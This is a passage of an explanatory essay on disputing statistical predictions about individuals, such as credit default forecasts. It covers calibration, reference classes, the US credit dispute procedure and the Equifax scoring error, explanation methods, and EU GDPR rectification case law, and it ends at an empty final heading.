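# What it means to correct a model's prediction about a person who disputes it

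## What a prediction about a person claims, and how it can be wrong

Lenders, insurers, parole boards and hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely something is to happen to a particular person, such as a borrower defaulting, a policyholder dying within the year, or a prisoner committing a violent crime after release. The model uses recorded facts about the person to calculate a forecast, which is the probability that a stated event will happen to that person by a stated date. The outcome is what actually happens by then. Institutions usually make their decisions before the outcome is known. A borrower can be denied a loan because of a forecast a year before anyone knows whether she would have defaulted, and if she objects in the meantime, it is not obvious what she could base her objection on.

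A lender's model gives Ana, an invented applicant, a 0.30 probability of defaulting within 12 months. The threshold, the forecast value at which the decision about a person changes, is 0.20, and the lender refuses everyone above it. Ana says the forecast is wrong. She is right that her file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to somebody else. Without that entry the model returns 0.24, which is still above the threshold, and Ana still says the forecast is wrong.

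### Four things Ana might dispute

When a person disputes a prediction that a lender used, her complaint could be about a fact in her record, the calculation that turned the record into a score, the forecast itself, or the decision the lender based on it. She needs different proof in each case.

The dispute over the unpaid debt is about the record, and documents can settle it without anyone knowing Ana's future. The same is true of a dispute about the calculation, where every entry in a file may be true but the score is wrong because the software does not do what its designers intended. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found both kinds of fault at Equifax, one of the country's largest credit reporting agencies. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that Equifax changed some code on March 17, 2022, which made certain scoring models use a fixed date instead of the current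 one. The error lasted until April 8 and gave more than 600,000 people scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores dropped by 25 points or more. A separate coding error that March corrupted the record itself by duplicating disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 files.

Suppose now that Ana's file is accurate and the software works. In the hard case, she still thinks the forecast is too high for someone like her. She may instead accept the forecast and object to the refusal. A lender that earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default breaks even at a default probability of 0.20, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. It therefore has a commercial reason to refuse people at 0.30, even though about 70 in every 100 of them would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat where to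 set the threshold as an ethical choice, because it determines how much risk the lender accepts of refusing people who would have repaid. No fact about Ana's finances can show that 0.20 is the wrong threshold.

Their notation distinguishes most of these disputes. The lender compares p̂(x̃) with τ, where x̃ is the stored record, p̂ the fitted model and τ the threshold. A false entry makes x̃ differ from the person's true features x. In a bad forecast, p̂ differs from p, the probability that the features warrant. An objection to the decision rule is an objection to τ. A coding error like Equifax's, which makes the computer return something other than p̂(x̃), has no symbol of its own.

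### One borrower and a thousand borrowers

Waiting 12 months to see whether Ana repays will do little to settle the dispute about the forecast, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1. A common way to score a forecast is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If Ana repays, the 0.30 forecast of default has an error of (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. If she defaults, the error is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The second error is larger, but a probability of 0.30 allows for both results.

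Comparing 0.30 with other forecasts for Ana does not help much either.

| Forecast | Squared error if she repays | Squared error if she defaults | Average over many people, 30% of whom default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If Ana repays, a forecast of 0.10 scores better than 0.30, and 0 scores better than both. But even when 0.30 is exactly right for every borrower, 70 per cent of them repay, so the worse forecast of 0.10 usually scores better on a single person. The last column avoids this problem by using the average squared error. For a forecast p and a true rate q, this is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call scores with this property proper scoring rules. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out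 that they are meant for comparing forecasters over repeated forecasts. For a single case, they do little more than quantify the feeling that 0.10 was "closer" for a borrower who repaid.

The outcomes of a large group can refute a probability forecast. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers each have a forecast default probability of 0.30, and that a lender accepts them all, which is necessary to observe every outcome. If the forecasts are right and the borrowers default independently of one another, the expected number of defaults is 300, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. Any count between 271 and 329 would be unremarkable. A count of 240 would be more than four standard deviations too low. Chance alone would produce it in fewer than one such group in 10,000, so it would refute the forecast for the group. This conclusion depends on the assumption of independence, because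 many borrowers default together in a recession, and the count can then be much further from 300 even if the forecasts are right.

Even a clear refutation doesn't show whether Ana's own forecast was wrong. A count of 240 could mean that all 1,000 forecasts were somewhat too high. It could equally mean that 0.30 was right for 500 borrowers and the other 500 should have had 0.18, and the count doesn't show which half Ana was in.

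### What calibration leaves open

A model is calibrated if, for every forecast value r it gives, the share of people with that forecast who have the outcome is r. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r, where s is the forecast and Y is the outcome.

Höltgen shows that if forecasts are calibrated on sets of cases with equal stakes, the total gain expected from the forecasts equals the total gain received. A lender with calibrated forecasts on each side of its threshold can therefore plan its business, because it knows how many borrowers will default. But it does not know which borrowers will default, which is what Ana's complaint is about.

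A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every evening is calibrated there, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. If wet and dry days alternate, checking only every second day shows that the first forecaster is miscalibrated on those days, but somebody has to think of making that check. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medical AI, makes the same point in technical terms, that calibration concerns the group of patients who receive the same output and guarantees nothing about the probability for any one of them.

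One remedy is to require calibration within groups too, e.g. among tenants, among nurses and among people under 30. Multicalibration requires this within many overlapping groups at once. It makes a model much harder to fault, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, observes that for any imperfect model one can define a group containing only the people it got wrong, and the model is not calibrated within that group. Each person belongs to some groups where an imperfect model's scores fit and to others where they do not. Hu disputes the common claim that a score calibrated within, say, racial groups "means the same thing" for any individual who receives it. The claim needs a reason why those groups, among all the groups the individual belongs to, determine the score's meaning, and Hu finds that its defenders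 give none.

This is an instance of the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of people whose outcomes are used to estimate one person's probability, and there is always more than one to choose from. Dawid's example is Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are sensible, and they will usually differ. Ana's class could be tenants, or nurses, or nurses who rent and have changed jobs in the past year. Each added detail shrinks the class, and there is no natural place to stop before it contains only Ana, whose outcome is the one being predicted.

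The choice can change a person's estimate greatly. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the type of model, the definitions of the measurements, the handling of missing data, the hospital that supplied the training cases and the random sample, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. On average, the models ranked a malignant case above a benign one about 92 or 93 per cent of the time, but their estimates for any single patient varied widely. With 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95 per cent of a patient's estimates covered a range of 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for the patient whose estimates varied most, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.10, which is common for this diagnosis, an average of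 11 per cent of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

Some of that scatter comes from training on patients in Rome or Malmö and testing on patients in Leuven, so the models were not all equally credible. But more data would not have removed the scatter. The span fell to 0.04 when the researchers changed only the random sample of 10,000 and held every other choice fixed. The rest of the scatter came from decisions that reasonable modellers make differently, and a patient normally sees the result of only one set of those decisions.

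### Three senses of "wrong"

When Ana says the forecast is wrong, she may mean that it doesn't match what happens, that it doesn't match what the available evidence supports, or that it comes from a faulty procedure. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws similar distinctions for weather forecasts, separating a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement, its match with the observations, and its value to the people who use it. The match with the observations corresponds to Ana's first sense, and value to users is relevant to her objection to the lender's decision.

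Nobody can tell whether a prediction is wrong in the first sense until the outcome is known, and even then one person's outcome is weak evidence. There may never be an outcome to check, because an applicant who is refused a loan has nothing to repay. The prediction may also affect the outcome, for instance if a high predicted risk of default leads to a high interest rate that makes default more likely.

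A prediction about a person can be wrong in one of the first two senses and right in the other. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively incorrect if it doesn't match the actual outcome (the lender refuses someone who would have repaid) and epistemically incorrect if it doesn't match what the person's features warrant. If Ana's features warrant 0.30, then refusing her is epistemically correct under the lender's policy even though she would have repaid. Barreñada and colleagues similarly say that two patients with identical values in the best possible model can have different outcomes, and that this does not invalidate the prediction.

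A faulty procedure is the easiest thing to establish early. An auditor can read the code, compare the file with the documents, and check whether the lender followed its own rules. But a fault in the procedure does not show that the number is too high. The CFPB says the fixed date in Equifax's code produced inaccurate scores in some instances, so a consumer who proved that the faulty code had run would have proved only that the score needed recalculating.

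The remaining question, and the hardest, is whether the prediction matches the evidence. This can be judged before Ana's outcome is known, because earlier borrowers have finished their 12 months, and their results show whether the model has been reliable for people with records like hers. But the judgement is always relative to some body of information. Dawid considers a second forecaster who has more information than the first. Suppose a second model also uses the rent payments of everyone to whom the first model gives 0.30, and it gives some of them 0.15 and others 0.50. If both models are valid for the information they use, the second model's forecasts will average 0.30 over the whole group, and the first model is as well calibrated as before. So Ana's rent receipts cannot show that 0.30 was a mistake given what the lender knew, but they can show that the lender now has a reason to use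 a different number. Dawid advises anyone with access to the deeper information to use it.

Dawid also sees a case for limiting the information a forecast uses. More detail makes a forecast harder to check against enough similar people, so a statute might reasonably restrict forecasters to a few characteristics. A person could then appeal on the ground that the forecast left out something relevant about her, and she would have to show that it did.

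### Hidden probabilities and constructed ones

An individual probability is the probability of an event for one person. Nobody ever observes one, because the event happens once or not at all. If the evidence supports some number for Ana, there are two competing accounts of what that number describes.

On one view, each person has a true probability that is fixed but that we cannot see. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets out this view and a problem with it, which is that we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether the true probabilities are fractions or only 0s and 1s. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) illustrates the problem with rain, and the same example works for loans. In one case, every borrower has a 0.30 probability of default. In the other, 30 per cent of borrowers were picked at random in advance and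 are certain to default, while the rest are certain to repay. Both cases produce the same data. In the second, a prediction of 0.30 is wrong for every borrower, but no lender could learn this from outcomes alone.

On the second account, there is no hidden true probability to discover. Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice about what to record about the situation and a rule that turns the record into a number. Even the usual odds at roulette reflect a decision to ignore how the ball is moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took some of that motion into account and predicted better. Dawid, who starts from betting odds rather than from models, likewise says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!"

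Dawid's result nevertheless comes close to giving each person a unique number. If two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge as the cases accumulate. But the result holds only in the limit. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not affect it, so it doesn't determine the number for any particular person, including Ana.

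Dawid and Höltgen differ slightly over whether a person can take a group's risk as their own. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. Dawid traces the figure to a genetic testing company's statement that carriers of BRCA mutations have a risk of "up to 87%", and asks whether Jolie was right to take it as her own. Höltgen answers that she was, provided one remembers that the risk, like any other probability, depends on a model.

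The choice between the accounts affects what Ana is complaining about more than how anyone would test her complaint. If true probabilities exist, she is saying that the lender got hers wrong, though neither she nor the lender can show what it is. If probabilities are constructed, she is saying that the lender's method left something out, put her in a poor reference class, or has predicted poorly for people like her. Either way, the available evidence is information about Ana, the outcomes of other people, and an inspection of the procedure. Dwork and colleagues take no side on whether Nature is random, and judge a model by whether a given set of tests can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with its forecasts. Roth and colleagues hold that individual probabilities are unknowable but can still be challenged, since two models that disagree about enough people can help to correct each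 other.

The constructed account suits a dispute better, because the lender can supply what it requires. Its drawback is that there is no correct figure for Ana to demand. If two sound methods put her on opposite sides of 0.20, both forecasts may be defensible, even though only one gets her the loan.

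## Correcting a credit record and recalculating the score

The false debt is the easiest part of Ana's complaint to settle, and the United States has a set procedure for it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing histories and sell them to lenders. Under the Act, anyone may dispute the accuracy or completeness of an item in their file, and the bureau must investigate. Equifax, one of the three national bureaus along with Experian and TransUnion, handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's 2025 order against it.

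### From the dispute letter to the new score

Ana begins by writing to the bureau. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises consumers to identify each error by its account number, explain why it is wrong, ask the bureau to remove or correct it, and enclose copies of supporting documents. Ana should also contact the debt collector that supplied the information (the "furnisher" in the Act). The bureau has five business days to notify the collector and usually 30 days to finish its investigation, with up to 15 more if Ana sends further information in the meantime.

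The bureau reduces Ana's explanation to one or two numeric codes and sends them to the collector, along with her documents and sometimes a short comment, through e-OSCAR, an online system that the bureaus own jointly. The collector replies with a two-digit code that confirms the item, changes it or deletes it, and the bureau updates the file to match. A reply that confirms the debt may show only that the collector still has the same false entry in its records. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted these replies without any review in the vast majority of disputes, even where the consumer's documents contradicted them. It also found that Equifax rejected reliable documents because they lacked some detail, such as the full account number. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings.

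If the collector cannot verify the debt, or never replies, the bureau must delete it. If the collector confirms it, the debt stays, and Ana can add a brief statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary. A loan officer might read the statement, but it doesn't change the score, because scoring software uses only the coded account data. Ana can also dispute the debt again, but after two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumes that any more are frivolous unless they contain new information. The CFPB found that Equifax had no effective way to recognise people who were disputing again because an error it had removed had come back.

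Suppose the collector agrees that the debt isn't Ana's, and the bureau removes it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's decision in *Gundersen v. Equifax Information Services et al* (2023), FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, licenses its software to the bureaus, which run it on a person's file each time a lender requests a score. The next score will therefore use Ana's corrected file, and the bureau has no old score to repair. A lender that already has a score won't see the effect of the correction until it requests another. Ana can have the bureau notify lenders that received her report in the past six months, but she will probably have to ask her own lender to request a new score.

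### Why the lender still refuses Ana

The lender runs its model on the corrected file and gets a default probability of 0.24. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a common choice for credit scoring, in which each entry adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of default. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Ana's odds have fallen from 0.30/0.70, or 0.429, to 0.24/0.76, or 0.316, so the false debt had multiplied them by about 1.36. Her odds would have to fall to 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, to reach the threshold, but her file has no other false entries to correct.

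The same correction would have got some other borrowers a loan.

| Forecast with the false debt | Forecast without it | Lender's decision after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.220 | 0.172 | accepts |
| 0.250 | 0.197 | accepts |
| 0.280 | 0.223 | still refuses |
| 0.300 | 0.240 | still refuses |

In this model, removing the debt changes the decision only for borrowers whose original forecast was between 0.20 and about 0.253.

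Freiesleben and colleagues prove a theorem about such corrections. They assume that the lender's model leads to the right decision whenever the features it receives are true. If a person then proves that her true features are x, not the recorded x̃, and the model gives a different decision for x, the decision she received was epistemically incorrect, because the decision for x is right by assumption. They argue that a lender can hardly reject this assumption without casting doubt on its own model. The borrower in the table whose forecast falls from 0.250 to 0.197 can use this argument to demand a loan.

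Ana can't use it, because the lender refuses her on both files. To rely on the assumption, she would also have to accept that the model is right about people with her true record, which she disputes.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of credit report errors suggests that results like Ana's are common. In the study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports with expert help, and 26 per cent found at least one possible error serious enough to affect a score. After disputes, 21 per cent of participants had a report changed and 13 per cent saw a score change. Only about 5 per cent, or roughly a quarter of those whose reports changed, moved into a better risk tier, where they could expect cheaper credit. About one participant in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

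That study is old, but newer surveys have measured fewer outcomes. In 2021 Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 34 per cent found at least one error. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors concerned personal details such as addresses, which don't normally affect a score. The survey didn't track what happened to scores after a correction.

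### Complaints and corrections since 2024

A consumer who cannot resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and records the response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports 3.2 million complaints in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, of which 5.8 million were about credit or consumer reporting. Companies closed 40 per cent of the 2025 credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a file, and 51 per cent with only an explanation. They gave nearly all the rest an administrative response, for instance because they suspected fraud or thought an unauthorised third party had filed the complaint.

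Accounts differ on whether consumers are getting more help or less. The news organisation ProPublica has reported that relief rates fell. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which mainly covers January 2024 to June 2025, supports this for one bureau, Experian, which reported relief in fewer complaints and gave more administrative responses. In a separate statement, the CFPB says the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. It attributes the large number of complaints partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools, and to businesses that try to raise people's scores by disputing accurate information.

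Both accounts can be true. Relief rose by about 60 per cent while complaints of all kinds roughly doubled, so the number of corrections could grow while the share of complaints that led to one fell. Abusive complaints would also lower the share without leaving anyone with a real error worse off. The figures are also uncertain, because the CFPB acknowledges that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief.

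The bureaus' use of administrative responses is hard to judge too. According to the CFPB, companies returned about 470,000 complaints on suspicion of fraud in 2025, and one national bureau accounted for more than 90 per cent of them. That bureau may have received nearly all the fraudulent complaints, or it may have been much quicker to suspect fraud. The bureaus and complainants also disagree about how many complainants had already tried the ordinary procedure. About 90 per cent of complainants said they had raised the problem with the bureau before, but from 2024 to mid-2025 Equifax confirmed this for only about 37 per cent and TransUnion for about 30 per cent, according to the CFPB.

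### Disputing the score itself

Ana might prefer to dispute the score rather than the file, but the procedure has no obvious place for that. The CFPB's order defines a dispute as one about an item of information in the consumer's file, and the file as the information that the bureau has recorded and kept. When a bureau calculates a score for a lender, no furnisher has supplied it, so the bureau has nobody to send the question to.

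The Act also requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the information they report about a person. After the Equifax coding error of 2022, borrowers who had applied for loans during those three weeks sued the company, which argued that this duty did not apply to scores. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack) reports that the judge found that the cases Equifax cited were different, because they involved scores that were misleading but correctly reported. She let the claim proceed in September 2023.

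The CFPB concluded in its 2025 order that Equifax had breached the accuracy duty by providing inaccurate scores. It traced the problem to "test code" that the company had introduced into a live scoring system, and imposed a $15 million penalty for this and for the company's failures in handling disputes. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to settle the borrowers' lawsuit, which covers about 4 million people. Split equally, that would be $25 each before any legal costs. In October, the deal still needed a final court hearing, according to Money Talks News' *You Could Get a Payment from Equifax's $100M Settlement* (2026). Equifax denies breaking the law, and a settlement would end the case without a final ruling on the legal question about scores.

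An engineer could have found Equifax's wrong scores by running the intended code on the same files with the correct date. But borrowers had little chance of finding them. Equifax says the coding error did not affect any information in consumers' credit reports. If so, a borrower could have checked every line of her report and found nothing to dispute.

Two scores for the same person can also differ when each is calculated correctly under its own model. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion Corp*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a man complained that a score he had bought from TransUnion was more than 100 points higher than the one a car dealer had received. TransUnion had sold him a VantageScore, while most lenders used the competing FICO score. The Act allows a bureau to give consumers a score that lenders don't widely use for home loans, provided it helps them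 understand how scoring assesses their credit behaviour. In October 2023 the court refused to let him sue on behalf of all the buyers, holding that a score could help consumers in this way without resembling a FICO score. The man himself said that the same number meant very different probabilities of default on the two scales, so the 100-point gap did not by itself show that the two models predicted different risks for him.

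Ana's remaining complaint is about the model's design, and the Act offers her little help with that, as the Gundersen case shows. An American Express representative phoned about a debt and asked for Don Gundersen. His mother apparently thought the caller meant her late husband, also called Don, and said that he had died five years earlier. Gundersen later discovered that all three bureaus were reporting him dead. He sued the bureaus, American Express and FICO. His claims against FICO depended on whether it was a consumer reporting agency, which the Act defines as a person who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide reports to third parties.

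The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah held that it was not. FICO earns a royalty on each score, but it doesn't see the person's file or know that a lender has asked for a score, and it develops its formula from data that doesn't identify anyone. Gundersen argued that FICO evaluates consumers by deciding how much each kind of entry should count. The court answered that choosing general weights is not the same as evaluating a particular person's information. The algorithm processes a particular person's data, but it is not a "person" under the Act. The court compared FICO to Microsoft, which makes Excel but doesn't perform the calculations that accountants do with it.

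The comparison with Excel is imperfect because an accountant chooses the formulas in a spreadsheet, while a bureau that runs FICO's software doesn't choose how heavily a missed payment counts. The bureau can remove a false entry and make sure the software runs properly, but the dispute procedure doesn't cover FICO, which sets the weights. It also doesn't cover a lender that built its own model, as in Ana's case, because a lender assessing its own applicants isn't providing reports to third parties. A borrower whose file is accurate and whose score was calculated correctly therefore has no one with whom she can dispute the forecast.

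### What an explanation can prove

Ana can still ask why the forecast was so high. US lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons, often using reason codes, which are standard phrases for the factors that lowered a score the most. If Ana has never missed a payment and receives the code for a serious delinquency, she knows to look for a false entry. She can't learn from the code how much the entry raised her forecast, or whether removing it would get her the loan.

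A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider the case of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records put her debt too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, and she knows that hers is already lower, she has found the error. But many changes could reverse the same decision, and the bank may tell her about a different one. Huang and Grote conclude that it is much easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

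It is harder to use an explanation to show that the forecast itself is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a German credit dataset and found that it refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Intuitively, asking for a larger loan shouldn't make someone a better risk. If the two applications deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake could be the acceptance at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right. Their theorem on counterfactuals is that a conflict with a sound intuition proves that a decision somewhere near the person's case is wrong, which isn't enough to overturn the decision in her own case.

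Their counterexample, put in terms of loans, shows that the gap is real. Suppose each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment is x, and the lender accepts anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The lender was right to refuse the first applicant because her true probability of repaying is only 0.20, even though the model is badly wrong and she has every reason to find the result arbitrary. The lender's mistake was accepting the second applicant, whose true probability is also below 0.5.

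Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about two other popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one person to estimate which features push the forecast up or down. If a feature pushes it the wrong way and the formula fits closely enough, some probability nearby is wrong, though every decision nearby may still be right. Anchors are sets of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. A conflict between an anchor and a sound rule can show that some decision nearby is wrong, but not that this person's decision is wrong.

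The German model classified 68 per cent of the test applicants correctly. Since 70 per cent of the applicants in the dataset were good risks, a lender that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. A poor record over many applicants is a better reason to distrust the model than one strange explanation, although it doesn't show that this applicant would have repaid.

A strange explanation may still justify a closer look at the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person can meet the lower standard by showing a serious possibility of error. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more could reasonably claim to have met it. Freiesleben and colleagues are more doubtful, because most models make errors somewhere, so finding an error in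 a similar case is only a weak sign that a particular decision is wrong. The two papers differ mainly on what the evidence is meant to achieve.

Huang and Grote also describe a complaint that a counterfactual can come close to proving. If an employer's model would have selected an applicant for an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he can object to its use of race without showing that its prediction was inaccurate. Finding such a counterfactual can take many attempts, because a model's output might change only when the applicant's race and sex both change. With three yes-or-no features there are seven combinations of changes to try, and with ten there are 1,023.

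Both papers therefore recommend trial access, which would let people enter a limited number of inputs they choose and see the results. Huang and Grote want a limit because too many queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information, and they suggest that case workers help people decide what to try. With trial access, Ana could enter her file without the false debt and learn that the forecast would be 0.24 before she spent a month on the dispute. She could then try a smaller loan, or a longer time in her job, to see what would bring it down to 0.20. But these forecasts would all come from the model she is disputing. If it overestimates the risk for people like her, they could be too high as well, and she would need evidence from outside the model to show that.

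## The legal right to have a prediction corrected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a wider right to correct information about themselves than the American credit dispute procedure does. It covers all personal data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held includes opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts. If Ana lived in the EU, her lender's forecast would probably be her personal data, just as her address is. She could ask the lender to correct it, but she would have difficulty proving her case.

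The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the lender. Article 16 gives the person the right to have inaccurate data rectified and incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". *Data subject rights in the era of AI* (Silva Gomes, 2025) points out that the GDPR doesn't define accuracy and that Article 16 doesn't specify what evidence the person must supply.

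Who bears the burden of proof depends on the provision. Article 5 requires the lender to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the accuracy principle, so the lender must defend its data if a regulator investigates. But a person who asks for rectification has to show that the data are wrong, according to *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024), so Ana would have to make that case if she wrote to the lender herself.

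Ana can do that easily for the false debt, since a letter from the collector would be enough. She wouldn't have to show that the error had harmed her. This helps her because the lender refuses her at 0.24 as well as at 0.30, and might otherwise argue that the correction makes no difference.

### What the EU court has decided

The CJEU has never ruled on whether a person can have a forecast rectified. Its decisions on related questions point in different directions.

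In *YS*, decided in 2014 under an earlier law, the court held that a person in an immigration case could not use the right to rectification to change the authorities' legal analysis. If a forecast is like a legal analysis, Ana can correct the facts that went into it but would need to rely on another area of law to challenge the conclusion.

In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that a candidate's answers in a professional exam and the examiner's comments on them were both personal data. It also held that whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which they were collected. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of a gap in his knowledge, and he can't correct it afterwards.

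A lender might use the same reasoning to argue that its record about Ana is accurate, because the model did return the 0.30 in her file. But the lender keeps that number to judge whether Ana will repay, and under *Nowak* its accuracy must be assessed against that purpose. A forecast that includes somebody else's debt serves this purpose badly, which Ana can prove by having the lender run the model again without the debt. To challenge the 0.24 that results, she would have to show that it too is a poor guide to her repayment, and *Nowak* doesn't specify how poor a guide has to be before it counts as inaccurate.

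The court came closest to Ana's situation in the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* reproduces and discusses. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection regulator for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint because nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking the law.

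The CJEU based its answer on Article 22, which in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It held that producing the score was itself such a decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. Noguera says companies had previously assumed they could avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision.

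Ana's lender calculates its own forecast and refuses everyone above 0.20, so Article 22 covers the refusal without the *SCHUFA* reasoning. To rely on the article, she has to show how the lender decides, but not that the forecast is wrong.

The German law at issue in *SCHUFA* also allowed an agency's score to take an unpaid debt into account only in certain circumstances, such as when a court had confirmed the debt, the debtor had acknowledged it, or the debtor had received two written reminders and had not contested it. A borrower in Ana's position could therefore sometimes keep a false debt out of her score by contesting it in time, without proving that it belonged to someone else. The German court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulated only the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

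In February 2025, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* considered how much a person may find out about the logic behind her credit score and how the accuracy of what the company discloses can be checked. The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Ana can use this ruling to learn how the lender reached 0.24, which she needs to know before she can prove anything about the score.

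### The evidence that *Deldits* allows

Two weeks later the court ruled on what evidence a person must supply. The CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) summarises the case, known as *Deldits*. Hungary had granted refugee status to VP, an Iranian, because of VP's transgender identity, then recorded VP as female in the asylum register. VP asked for a correction to male and submitted medical certificates. The asylum authority refused because VP had not provided proof of surgery.

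The court first applied the *Nowak* test and reasoned that if the purpose of the entry was to identify VP, the accurate entry would appear to be the gender VP lived in. According to *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment*, the text of the ruling published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, an authority may ask the person for "relevant and sufficient evidence" of the inaccuracy, as far as is reasonable. It may never make the correction depend on proof of surgery, and a medical certificate can be enough.

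Some national courts may not follow the ruling. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, reports that Hungary's highest court has since taken a different view of what makes gender data accurate, and argues that the court's decision breaches EU law.

*Deldits* helps Ana because it prevents a controller from demanding whatever proof it likes. A lender that insisted on proof that she will repay would be asking for something nobody could reasonably supply. But she would still have to show that 0.24 is inaccurate, and in *Deldits* the court could compare the register with a fact about VP's present life.

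The legislation had not changed by late 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that under the package Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. In mid-November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the amendments as planned.

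### The verifiability problem

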